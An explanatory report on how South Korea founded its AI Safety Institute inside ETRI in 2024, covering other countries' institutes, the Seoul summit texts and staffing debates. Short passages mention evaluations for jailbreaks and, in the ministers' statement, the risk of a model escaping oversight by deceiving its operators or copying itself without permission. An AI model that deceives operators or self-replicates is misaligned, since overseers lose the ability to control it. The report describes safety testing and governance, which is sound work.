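# The founding of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, 2024

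## What is an AI safety institute, and which countries had one before South Korea?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate them. South Korea opened one on 27 November 2024, six months after promising it at the AI Seoul Summit, which it co-hosted with Britain. The Korean government placed the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body in Daejeon. Britain, the United States and Japan had each set one up in the year or so before, and each had chosen a different kind of host organization.

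### Testing, research and advice

AI safety institutes mainly test AI models. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that safety evaluations were central to the work of all three. An evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give an AI model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm. They also tested whether models could carry out a series of steps on their own in ways that people might struggle to control, and whether users could prompt them to ignore their safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak.

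The tests are far from perfect, which is one reason the institutes also do research. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper for the British institute, that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a system's abilities. It planned research on this problem and on safeguards that companies and universities were neglecting.

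The institutes also give advice and share their methods. The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The American institute published draft guidance in July 2024 on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse powerful models. Japanese officials matched the terms in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in the main American framework for managing AI risk, so that companies could see how the two correspond.

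The Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that it is unusual for one government body to combine research, testing and guidance. It explained that AI was moving so fast, with so many open scientific questions, that governments needed in-house experts in all three.

### Not a regulator, and not a company safety team

An AI safety institute can find that a model is dangerous without having any authority over what is done about it. The British ministry wrote that its institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. Under the ministry's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test.

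Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' lack of powers has mostly helped, because it spared them a good deal of bureaucracy and kept them out of political fights over a very valuable industry. They also suggest that being part of government still gave the institutes leverage, because companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily risked tougher rules later.

The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, a binding law, and also represents the EU in meetings of the safety institutes. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office is not really an AI safety institute. One of its concerns was that enforcing the law against AI companies may make it harder for the office to win their trust.

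Company safety teams run many of the same kinds of tests as a safety institute, but the British ministry said that company testing had no common standard of quality and that nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests, such as those touching on national security, also require secret knowledge that only governments have. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), before the British institute began its work, this sort of testing was possible only inside firms that had a market incentive to press on regardless of the results.

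The point about verification also applies to the British institute, because outsiders could learn little more than that a test had taken place. TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

CSIS compared the institutes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, which manufacturers use in their advertising. By this reasoning, a government tester helps the industry because customers buy what they trust. The comparison somewhat overstates the institutes' powers, since the highway agency can also order recalls and the British, American and Japanese institutes had no such power.

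### How the idea arose around Bletchley Park

Britain invented the AI safety institute between April and November 2023. In April the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and modelled it on the unit that had handled COVID-19 vaccines. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release.

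TIME reports that British officials and the companies then negotiated over what "access" meant. Officials first asked for the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are in effect a company's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then realized they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and dropped the request. There was still a worry that company employees would watch the government's tests and adjust their models to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

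I would not read this as a story of British weakness in particular.

 Any institute without legal powers is in the same position, and sees what the companies agree to show it.

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become a permanent institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there signed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They were worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of AI systems, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. On 2 November the British government launched its institute, describing it in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* as the world's first.

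The United States had announced its institute the day before. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced Japan's in December. The Centre for Future Generations attributes the quick spread partly to rivalry between governments that each wanted to shape international rules according to their own ideas.

### Three designs

Britain put its institute inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The taskforce's researchers became its first staff, and the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which in practice meant testing frontier models and doing safety research in-house. By October 2024 it was the only one of the three that had published significant work on concrete evaluations, according to Araujo and colleagues. In July 2026 the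 government broke up the ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to *Machinery of Government changes*.

The United States placed its institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency with a long history of developing technical standards for industry. The institute's task reflected that history. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked the institute to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The department also asked it to provide test environments for outside researchers and to evaluate the most advanced models.

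The US AI Safety Institute's founding date depends on the source. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), dates the announcement to 1 November 2023, while a table by the Cabinet Office of Japan lists the founding as February 2024. The later date fits the Centre for Future Generations' timeline, in which the institute's leadership arrived that month.

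Japan's institute, which opened on 14 February 2024, is organised differently from the others. The economy ministry's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), places it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that works on digital policy and security. But the IPA supplies only the secretariat. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded the institute jointly, and a council of ministries under the Cabinet Office discusses its important business. The institute surveys AI risks, develops evaluation methods and standards, and gathers information from companies and universities.

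Japan's AI Safety Institute does not do laboratory research. "AISI is not an R&D organization", its staff wrote in *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). Araujo and colleagues expected it to draw on tests and research by other countries' institutes instead of developing its own.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes the British institute as combining policy and technical decisions within a single ministry, and the American one as a joint effort by NIST and the State and Commerce departments. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set policy, and the institute carries out the technical work. The report says these differences make it harder for countries to work together.

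Two of the three institutes have changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the ministry attributed the change to the institute's focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

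### Was South Korea's the sixth?

Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute* (2024) called the Korean institute the world's sixth national research institute of its kind. The article named Britain and the United States as having two of the earlier five but did not list the other three, so they have to be inferred.

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre dating from 2022, as the country's AI safety institute. Canada's government announced an institute in April 2024 and launched it on 12 November, about two weeks before South Korea's opened. Araujo and colleagues had already counted Canada's institute in October, though they had seen no public updates about it, while CSIS still listed it that autumn as a plan, alongside Korea's.

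| What one counts | Already in place | South Korea's position |
|---|---|---|
| The "first wave" of closely similar institutes | Britain, United States, Japan | Fourth |
| National bodies that their governments call AI safety institutes | The same three, Singapore, Canada | Sixth |
| All the similar bodies that Araujo and colleagues list | The same five, the EU AI Office, France's AI evaluation centre | Eighth |

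The newspaper probably meant the middle row. It referred to national institutes, which excludes the EU, and France had not yet named the French centre, a joint programme of two research organisations, as its safety institute. This reading is not certain, because including the EU and overlooking Canada also gives six. "Sixth" is defensible either way, but it does not mean that five equivalent laboratories were already running. Singapore had given an existing centre a new role, Canada's institute was days old, and Japan's did no research of its own.

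### The Korean ministry and its research institute

In July 2024 SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, reviewed the British, American and Japanese institutes in *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), a report on the progress of AI safety institutes abroad. SPRi expected such an institute to develop tests, basic safety technology and standards, conduct policy research, and work with industry and other governments. It wanted the institute to do this without hindering private innovation.

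The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or MSIT, planned the Korean institute and now oversees it. The ministry is responsible for national research policy and for much of the country's telecommunications and digital policy, including AI.

ETRI, the host, is a government-funded research institute, the Korean term for a public research body that is largely financed by the state and has its own staff and pay rules. Its engineers are best known for their work on the digital mobile phone network that South Korea launched commercially in 1996. ETRI is a working laboratory, unlike the Japanese secretariat, and is outside the ministry, unlike the original British unit.

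## What did South Korea promise at the AI Seoul Summit?

South Korea promised to open an AI safety institute before the end of 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced the plan on 21 May in his opening remarks at the AI Seoul Summit. The next day, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told reporters that the institute would be at ETRI. Neither man specified its budget, staff numbers or legal powers. The other governments at the summit praised safety institutes, but their joint texts did not oblige any country to set one up.

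### The April plan

The promise grew out of a policy for computer chips, one of South Korea's main exports. On 9 April 2024 Yoon attended a government meeting on the semiconductor industry, where officials announced the AI-Semiconductor Initiative, a plan to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The Seoul business daily Asia Economy reported in *'AI-Semiconductor Initiative' Promotion..."Leap to 3rd Place in the AI World"* that the government would concentrate public research on nine technologies, including AI safety, low-power chips, cloud computing and more general AI models. Yoon said 9.4 trillion won (about $6.9 billion) would be invested in AI by 2027, according to BusinessLIVE (2024), with a separate fund of 1.4 trillion won for AI chip companies.

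The ministries gave the details on 25 April in *AI-반도체 이니셔티브* (2024), the full text of the initiative. They traced the dangers of AI to three main sources: the built-in limits of the technology, human misuse and the growing autonomy of AI systems. They proposed research into ways to explain how a neural network reaches its results, find and remove bias, detect deepfakes and predict how deepfakes spread online. They also wanted defences against attacks on AI models, such as stealing a model or poisoning the data it learns from.

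The most ambitious item was "alignment", which the ministries described as technology that lets humans control and adjust what a highly autonomous AI does. Developers already trained models on human feedback for this purpose. The ministries wanted to go further, for example with automated alignment, in which AI systems would keep an artificial general intelligence under control. The science ministry was to start the safety research in 2025 and have explanation and alignment techniques by 2027.

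The April text did not include a safety institute, although it provided for new organisations such as a national AI committee under the president, a hub for AI research and a Korean-American centre for AI chips. In that text, AI safety was still a set of research projects that existing laboratories could carry out. In July the software policy institute SPRi wrote that the government had made its plan for an institute official at the Seoul summit. That wording suggests some earlier, unofficial discussion, but it is unclear how far this had got by April.

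### Two days in May

The leaders met by video on the evening of 21 May. Yoon devoted one sentence of his remarks to the institute before turning to innovation. In the foreign ministry's unofficial translation, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he welcomed the leading role of Britain and the United States in setting up safety institutes, then said South Korea "also plans to launch" one, which would serve as "a node of the global network".

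The English wording in Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* is a little weaker than the foreign ministry's "plans to launch". In the article, Yoon undertakes to "promote the establishment" of an institute in order to join the network. "Promote" is a common translation of the Korean *chujin*, which officials use for advancing a project at almost any stage, from a first study to construction. The ministry's wording therefore probably sounds more settled to an English reader than the original did to a Korean one.

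Asia Economy described the speech as Yoon's first public announcement of the plan. Citing an official in the presidential office, it reported that the government hoped to set up the institute within the year. The government was still discussing "where and how to set it up" and working out the details, including where the money would come from.

The official described the planned institute as a "national research institution", which could mean either a new independent body or a unit inside an existing one. It would work with companies and universities, because AI was developing too fast for the state to manage alone. SK, Samsung and Naver had already begun setting up centres for the reliability of their own AI, and the official expected these centres and university laboratories to take on part of the domestic work. The government also wanted alliances with the American, British and Japanese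 institutes.

A day later, on 22 May, Lee hosted the ministers' session at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. At the press briefing afterwards, he announced that the government planned to open the AI safety institute at ETRI. Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quotes his reason for creating it: "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society". He also promised closer cooperation among safety institutes, work on international standards, and measures such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content. According to a headline in KERC's *What's new in Korea?* (2024), a newsletter on research cooperation between Korea and Europe, Lee repeated the deadline of "this year".

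The government is unlikely to have chosen a host overnight. More likely, the science ministry already had ETRI in mind, and the presidential office either left Lee to announce it or did not yet regard the choice as final. Either way, the plan became much more specific between one evening and the next afternoon. Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* later made the same point about the two announcements.

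### What the countries signed together

The summit produced three joint texts, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the first two on 21 May. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the third on 22 May. All three deal with safety institutes in rather careful language.

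In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders wrote that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to create or expand safety institutes. The same sentence also covers research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", so a country could sign without having or wanting a safety institute. The leaders also said they would "strive to promote cooperation" on safety research between these bodies.

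The second text, an annex to the declaration, is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It is the founding document of the international network that Yoon wanted to join. The leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop" such a network and said its members' activities "may include" sharing information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, monitoring incidents in which AI causes harm, exchanging tests or writing them together, and setting up shared technical resources. As CSIS observed before the network's first meeting, the leaders set no specific goals and no mechanism for working together.

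The UK government's press release of 21 May overstated the agreement, saying it had "committed nations to work together to launch" the network. The network's initial membership shows how loose the commitment was. Germany and Italy signed the statement, but CSIS reported that neither was on the list of members the United States confirmed in September. The list did include Kenya, which had not signed the statement.

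The ministers' statement of 22 May is the most practical of the three. The ministers said they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", through their safety institutes or similar bodies, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They added that tests should take account of the world's different cultures and languages. This was useful for South Korea because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Korean, and a Korean institute would be well placed to check.

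The ministers also wanted governments to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They singled out two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. Identifying these thresholds requires people who can test models, which is an argument for having an institute, but the ministers did not say that each country must do the work itself.

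The institute was therefore South Korea's own initiative. Yoon announced the plan in his opening remarks, and the leaders then endorsed efforts already under way, including South Korea's, in the Seoul Declaration. Asia Economy later called the institute a follow-up to the declaration, which slightly reverses the order of events.

### How firm was the pledge?

The three official statements from the two days differ a good deal in what they specified. A dash marks a point missing from the published remarks.

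| | Yoon, 21 May | Presidential office, 21 May | Lee, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | – | Under discussion | ETRI |
| Deadline | – | Within 2024 | Within 2024 |
| Budget | – | Under discussion | – |
| Number of staff | – | – | – |
| Legal powers | – | – | – |

The government had committed to a place and a date, both of which anyone could check by the end of December. It had said nothing definite about what would determine the institute's capacity, such as the size of its staff. A director and four researchers at ETRI would have fulfilled the promise as well as a laboratory of two hundred people.

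Canada's government had set aside C$50 million for its planned AI safety institute as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. South Korea's April initiative was much larger, at 9.4 trillion won, but the government had not publicly assigned any of that money to a safety institute.

Nothing in the pledge was legally binding. In the joint texts, the signatories used the language of a political statement ("support", "intend" and "plan") and attached no penalties. No South Korean law backed the country's own promise either, and the AI Basic Act was still a bill in May 2024. When the ministries summarised the bill in the April initiative, they listed support for research and training, duties for high-risk AI, and watermarks on AI-generated content, but not a safety institute.

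Yoon was under political pressure to deliver. He had made the promise as co-host, in front of the leaders of the countries whose institutes he hoped to work with, and his office had added a deadline seven months away. Missing the deadline would have been embarrassing but would have had no worse consequences.

### Why officials wanted an institute

In his speech, Yoon said that AI safety was needed to protect democracy and people's well-being, and he mentioned fake news made with deepfakes and a widening digital divide. His officials talked more about other countries. Asia Economy presented the plan as a response to the United States, Britain and Japan, which had each founded an institute while South Korea had none, and described AI as a technology that "determines national power".

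The planned network made this gap more visible. On the first day of the summit, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the American institute and announced that the world's safety institutes would meet in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. South Korea was hosting the summit but had no obvious representative to send to that meeting. It did not need an institute to join the network: CSIS counted France, Kenya and Australia among the first members, and none of them had an official safety institute at that point. But a country without one would have had little to contribute to joint testing, and Yoon clearly wanted South Korea to be more than an observer.

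The third motive was to become a top-three AI power, though its link to safety is less obvious. The presidential official said only that AI safety was among the nine tasks meant to get the country there. The ministries gave more of an argument in their April text, calling safety a precondition for lasting innovation and for getting ahead of competitors. They also listed it among the specialised fields in which South Korea might take an early lead and overtake its rivals.

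This makes sense given how the ministries saw South Korea's position. They scored its AI technology at 88.9 in 2022, with the United States at 100, and wrote that the gap had begun to widen again since the arrival of generative AI. Competing with American companies on model size was not promising, but safety research was a younger field with room for a latecomer. The ministries offered no evidence, however, that being good at safety research would lift a country into the top three.

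The summit also offered South Korea prestige. The presidential office told Asia Economy that the Seoul texts outranked the Bletchley Declaration because heads of state had adopted them, and that hosting the meeting showed South Korea's determination to lead. An institute would give the country a lasting result from the summit.

### Andrew Ng's warning

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and Stanford professor, used his keynote speech at the summit to warn against regulation. He asked governments to distinguish between a technology and its applications, and said that what matters is telling good uses from bad, because the same language model can go into a medical device, a chatbot or a deepfake. "If regulations succeed, everyone will become a loser", Daum News quotes him as saying, because fewer people would have access to AI. He was especially worried about rules for open-source models, which anyone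 can download and modify.

Ng's distinction is reasonable for deepfakes, where the harm depends on how somebody uses the tool, but it works less well for the risks that the ministers singled out the same day. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it is dangerous as soon as it is widely available, whatever its developer intended. Sorting good applications from bad ones comes too late in such a case, so somebody has to test the model itself.

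An institute that tests models without regulating them avoids part of the disagreement because it doesn't take any models off the market. Ng's supporters might still reply that people tend to use test results to argue for new laws.

The South Korean government was closer to Ng on regulation than its talk of safety might suggest. Its delegation had argued for minimal rules at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to avoid holding back the industry, according to an account published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On the day of Ng's speech, Google, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and other companies pledged at a forum alongside the summit to develop AI safely and sustainably, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

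South Korea widened the summit's agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and critics complained that this diluted what had made the Bletchley meeting distinctive. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, granted that the criticism had "some merit".

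## Why was the institute placed inside ETRI, and how was it prepared?

The government most likely chose ETRI for speed. ETRI already had a legal identity, a payroll and laboratories, and the government had about seven months to keep its promise. This is an inference, because the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, did not explain the choice when he named ETRI as the host in May 2024. The choice got the institute open on time but made it dependent on ETRI for staff and money, and by September 2026 a lawmaker wanted to change that.

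### From May to November

Government officials first visited the existing institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. According to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, they then worked out the Korean institute's purpose, its functions and how it would operate through advisory committees and a preparatory committee. The newspaper did not report who sat on these committees or whether any member argued for a different host.

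SPRi published its review of the foreign institutes on 23 July, two months after Lee's announcement. It described how each institute fitted into its host. Britain had organised its institute like a start-up inside a ministry, with the research team reporting directly to the minister so that it could move quickly. In Japan, the host agency formed five teams from its digital infrastructure centre to act as the secretariat, and a steering committee met every month. In the United States, NIST had formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, which gave a small institute access to a lot of outside expertise.

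As a lesson for South Korea, SPRi noted that other countries had put AI specialists in charge and given them authority over the main decisions. It wanted a top-level body, such as the presidential AI committee, to keep safety policy in line with the national strategy and with foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. It also wanted the government to use companies' own testing methods, including the safety framework that Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, had published in June.

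SPRi's most important advice was that South Korea needed a legal basis that defined the institute's functions and allowed it to bring in good people and technology from the private sector. The government opened the institute without that legal basis. The AI Basic Act, which contains a provision on the institute, passed only in December. SPRi did not recommend a host, perhaps because the minister had already named one.

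By late September the government had moved its deadline from the end of the year to the end of November, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024). On 18 October the ministry, now under Yoo Sang-im, presented its plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member policy-making body that includes the prime minister, other ministers and people from outside government.

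Asia Economy reported that the committee "deliberated and approved" one of the two main items on its agenda, a three-year plan for cloud computing, but only "shared" the other, the plan for the safety institute. The ministry seems not to have needed the committee's consent to create a new organisation inside ETRI.

The plan called for three research divisions, covering safety policy, evaluation and technology, with a small initial staff from ETRI and people seconded from elsewhere. The divisions closely match the work SPRi had outlined in July, but this does not show that one followed the other, because SPRi and the ministry had studied the same three countries.

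The ministry apparently meant to open the institute before the first meeting of the international network, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. But the new director, Kim Myung-joo, went to San Francisco first, and the opening ceremony followed on 27 November, as reported in Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

### What else could the government have done?

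The government could have founded a new public institute, set up a unit in the ministry or used an existing research institute. It does not seem to have published a comparison of these options, but their main drawbacks are fairly clear.

| Option | Time | Legislation | Pay | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public institute | Probably more than a year | A new or amended law, almost certainly | Own pay rules, within its budget | Greatest |
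| Unit in the ministry | Months | Probably only a decree | Civil-service scales, unless the government makes exceptions | Least, because staff answer to the minister |
| Part of an existing institute | Months | None | The host's pay rules | Depends on the host |

Creating a new institute would have required going to parliament. The 2013 text of the law on government-funded science institutes allows such institutes to be founded only as that law provides, and it makes each one a separate legal person. The English version published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2023), still includes articles on both points.

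Needing its own law would have been a serious obstacle for the institute in 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and the government was already trying to pass the AI Basic Act. Waiting for a second law could easily have made the institute miss the deadline.

A ministry unit would have been closer to the original British design, but it would also have put the institute under South Korea's civil-service pay scales. The British case suggests that a government can work around such limits. Asia Economy reported that salaries at the British institute were as high as 200 million won a year (roughly $140,000), which made it easier to recruit good people.

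The third option had become more attractive that year. In January 2024 the finance ministry took the government-funded science institutes off its list of public institutions. This ended 16 years of central rules on their staffing and personnel costs, according to Asia Economy's *22 Science and Technology Research Institutes Deregistered as Public Institutions*. On 26 June, a month after Lee's announcement, the government also allowed the institutes to spend their technology royalties on pay.

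ETRI had more to gain from the royalty rule than any other institute. It had earned 101.2 billion won (about $73 million) in royalties over the previous three years, Asia Economy reported. The day after the rule change, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said the change had opened a way to recruit the best scholars for the safety institute.

The pay gap with industry was still large. The newspaper reported that Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses, while one of the best-paid heads of a government-funded institute earned half that. Royalties could help ETRI make one or two exceptional offers, but matching industry pay for a whole team of researchers would cost much more.

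Some of the new freedom also came too late for the opening. The ministry issued the detailed operating rules, which let institutes recruit eminent scholars through a special procedure, on 4 February 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Research Institutes Hire World-Renowned Scholars as 'National Special Research Fellows'*.

### Why ETRI in particular?

None of this explains why the government chose ETRI over the other research institutes, and Lee gave no reason in the remarks Daum News quoted. Bang did offer an argument about pay, but a month after the decision and as head of ETRI.

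ETRI's expertise is a plausible reason for placing the institute there. At the end of 2023, ETRI had about 2,700 employees, including about 1,900 researchers, according to its MWC Barcelona entry, *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. Few public bodies in South Korea could have lent the new institute engineers with AI experience.

ETRI had done less work on the safety of the most advanced models. It promoted its international standards for data quality in machine learning as a contribution to AI safety and reliability. Good data makes an AI system more dependable, but a data standard is of little use for testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon.

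A more relevant example is 정 (2024), *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, a survey from ETRI's technology policy division that compared Korean and foreign experts' views on what companies should do to reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence. It covered practices such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, containing such models and pausing the training of dangerous ones. So at least one person at ETRI was already following the international debate on frontier AI before the institute opened. But ETRI would still have had to build most of a testing laboratory from scratch.

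The ministry may also have wanted to keep its influence over the institute. It had planned the project and already worked with ETRI, whereas a university or a new agency would have been freer to act independently. Nobody in the government is on record giving this reason.

### Is it a division of ETRI or an affiliated institute?

The institute is almost certainly an internal division of ETRI, although press descriptions vary. Asia Economy described it as a new organisation "within" ETRI in October 2024 and as an "affiliate" on opening day. The ZDNet Korea article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) called it a *buseol* (부설), or attached, institute of ETRI.

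*Buseol* ("attached") can be a loose description, but it is also a distinct category of Korean public laboratory. In January 2024 there were 21 government-funded science institutes under the national research council and four attached ones, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon's Decision Lifts 'Public Institution' Shackles on Science and Technology Research Institutes*. One of the four was almost certainly the cybersecurity laboratory mentioned in Asia Economy's *Gwangju City Signs MOU with National Security Technology Research Institute*, which had been affiliated with ETRI since the laboratory was founded in 2000.

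ETRI appears to count the AI Safety Institute as one of its own departments and the older cybersecurity laboratory as something separate. The best evidence is the list of departments on ETRI's website, which places the institute between the ICT Strategy Research Laboratory and a department for aerospace semiconductors but omits the cybersecurity laboratory.

This evidence comes from a website rather than a legal document, so it falls slightly short of proof, but it fits the October plan, under which the ministry created the institute within ETRI and staffed it with ETRI employees. The confusion is understandable because the institute has its own name, website and director, and Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page shows the director at the top of the chart, with no mention of ETRI. Asia Economy's word "affiliate" may partly result from translation, since the newspaper used AI to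 help produce the English article.

The institute is a division of ETRI and not a separate legal entity, so ETRI employs its staff and signs its contracts. Job applicants must apply through ETRI's recruitment site, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page. Government money for the institute presumably goes through ETRI's accounts too, as a line in a much larger budget. The director probably needs ETRI's approval to offer a specialist more than ETRI normally pays.

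In return, the institute did not have to wait for its first recruits, because eight ETRI employees were working there on secondment on opening day. It also did not have to build an administration, whereas a new public institute would have had to hire accountants and personnel staff before it could test anything.

### Why Pangyo?

The institute is on the fourth floor of the Global R&D Center in Pangyo, a technology district in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. ETRI's headquarters are in the Daedeok research complex in Daejeon, about 150 kilometres away. Bang's press conference in June 2024 included the plan to put the institute in Pangyo, so ETRI had chosen the site within about a month of the summit.

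Officials do not seem to have explained the choice of location, but recruitment is the obvious reason. The institute needed people who could also work for Naver, which has its headquarters in the same city, or for the many other technology companies in and around Seoul. Having to move to Daejeon would have given them another reason to decline. Pangyo is also more convenient for meeting companies, and supporting Korean AI companies was one of the three goals in the October plan.

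The location was probably easy to arrange. ETRI has research divisions for the capital region, the southeast and the southwest, so it was used to running offices outside Daejeon.

However, the Pangyo location weakens the argument that the institute could share ETRI's researchers. An engineer at ETRI's laboratories in Daejeon can't easily spend an afternoon a week helping with a test in Pangyo. The government seems to have cared more about hiring new people than about daily contact with ETRI's existing researchers.

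### The case for independence

Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee, made the main argument against placing the institute inside ETRI on 28 September 2026. According to 김, Lee said this made it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate AI independently. He wanted parliament to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its staff. Figures he obtained from the ministry and the institute showed that only six people at the institute carried out technical tests of AI models.

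On opening day, before Lee's proposal, Asia Economy had already linked the institute's staff shortage to its status under ETRI. A separate institute could set its own salaries and hiring priorities. But if parliament granted these powers without changing the budget, the institute could offer higher salaries only by employing fewer people.

Lee's point about independent evaluation is harder to assess, because 김's article gives no example of ETRI interfering with a test. But ETRI may have a conflict of interest. It has its own AI laboratories and earns royalties from its technology, presumably in large part from Korean companies. The institute may have to test models made by those laboratories or companies. Legal separation would remove this conflict, but the institute would probably still depend on the science ministry, which is also responsible for promoting the Korean AI industry.

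The British, American and Japanese institutes count against Lee's argument, because they all sit inside larger public bodies too. Director Kim told 김 that Britain was ahead of everyone in evaluating AI. Its institute achieved this without legal independence, thanks to funding, competitive salaries and strong support from the prime minister at the time. South Korea could probably make much of the same progress without changing its institute's status, if the government were willing to pay for it.

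The director, Kim, did not address independence in the comments quoted in 김's article. Kim said that South Korea was strengthening its testing to catch up with Britain, and that people were increasingly discussing how safety institutes could serve as objective national bodies when decisions are made about whether to control a model. The second remark slightly helps Lee's case, since an institute with that role would need people to believe it was objective. The article includes no reply from the ministry.

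The case for staying inside ETRI therefore has to rest on two practical advantages, speed and access to ETRI's researchers and administration. Speed was a good reason in 2024, when the government had a deadline to meet, but it no longer matters now that the institute is open. Access is still useful while the institute is so small. Separating would take up the time of a staff that has little to spare, and ETRI might want its seconded employees back.

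As a compromise, the government could formally make the institute an attached institute, like the cybersecurity laboratory. Attached institutes usually have more control over their budgets and recruitment than ordinary divisions. This would be a smaller step than the one Lee proposed, and it might not require a change to the AI Basic Act.

Lee does not appear to have introduced an amendment by the time he made his proposal. 김 reported the call for a change in the law but no bill. Lawmakers had introduced nine other bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills 안 described covered topics including AI agents, training data, the labelling of AI-generated content and the protection of workers and children, but not the institute's independence.

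Even so, one of those bills could make the question more urgent. On 3 August, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Someone would have to determine which models qualified, and the institute would be an obvious candidate to test them. A company whose model was designated would have good reason to ask who employed the testers.

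## Who was chosen as the first director, and how?

Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, became the institute's first director on 12 November 2024, about two weeks before it opened. He still held the post in November 2026. In June 2024, the day after the government relaxed the rules on pay, ETRI's president had publicly named a different candidate, an AI executive at Naver. Officials do not appear to have explained how the search moved from that candidate to Kim.

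### The candidate from Naver

At his press conference on 27 June, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, mentioned Ha Jung-woo. Ha ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the Naver subsidiary that develops the company's large AI models. Asia Economy quotes Bang as saying Ha was "also a candidate", which suggests ETRI was considering others, but Bang named nobody else.

There is no sign that Ha had applied or agreed to anything, and the newspaper treated the remark as a hint. Bang called the job "a position that even top talents would covet" because it meant running the country's only institute of its kind and handling national tasks.

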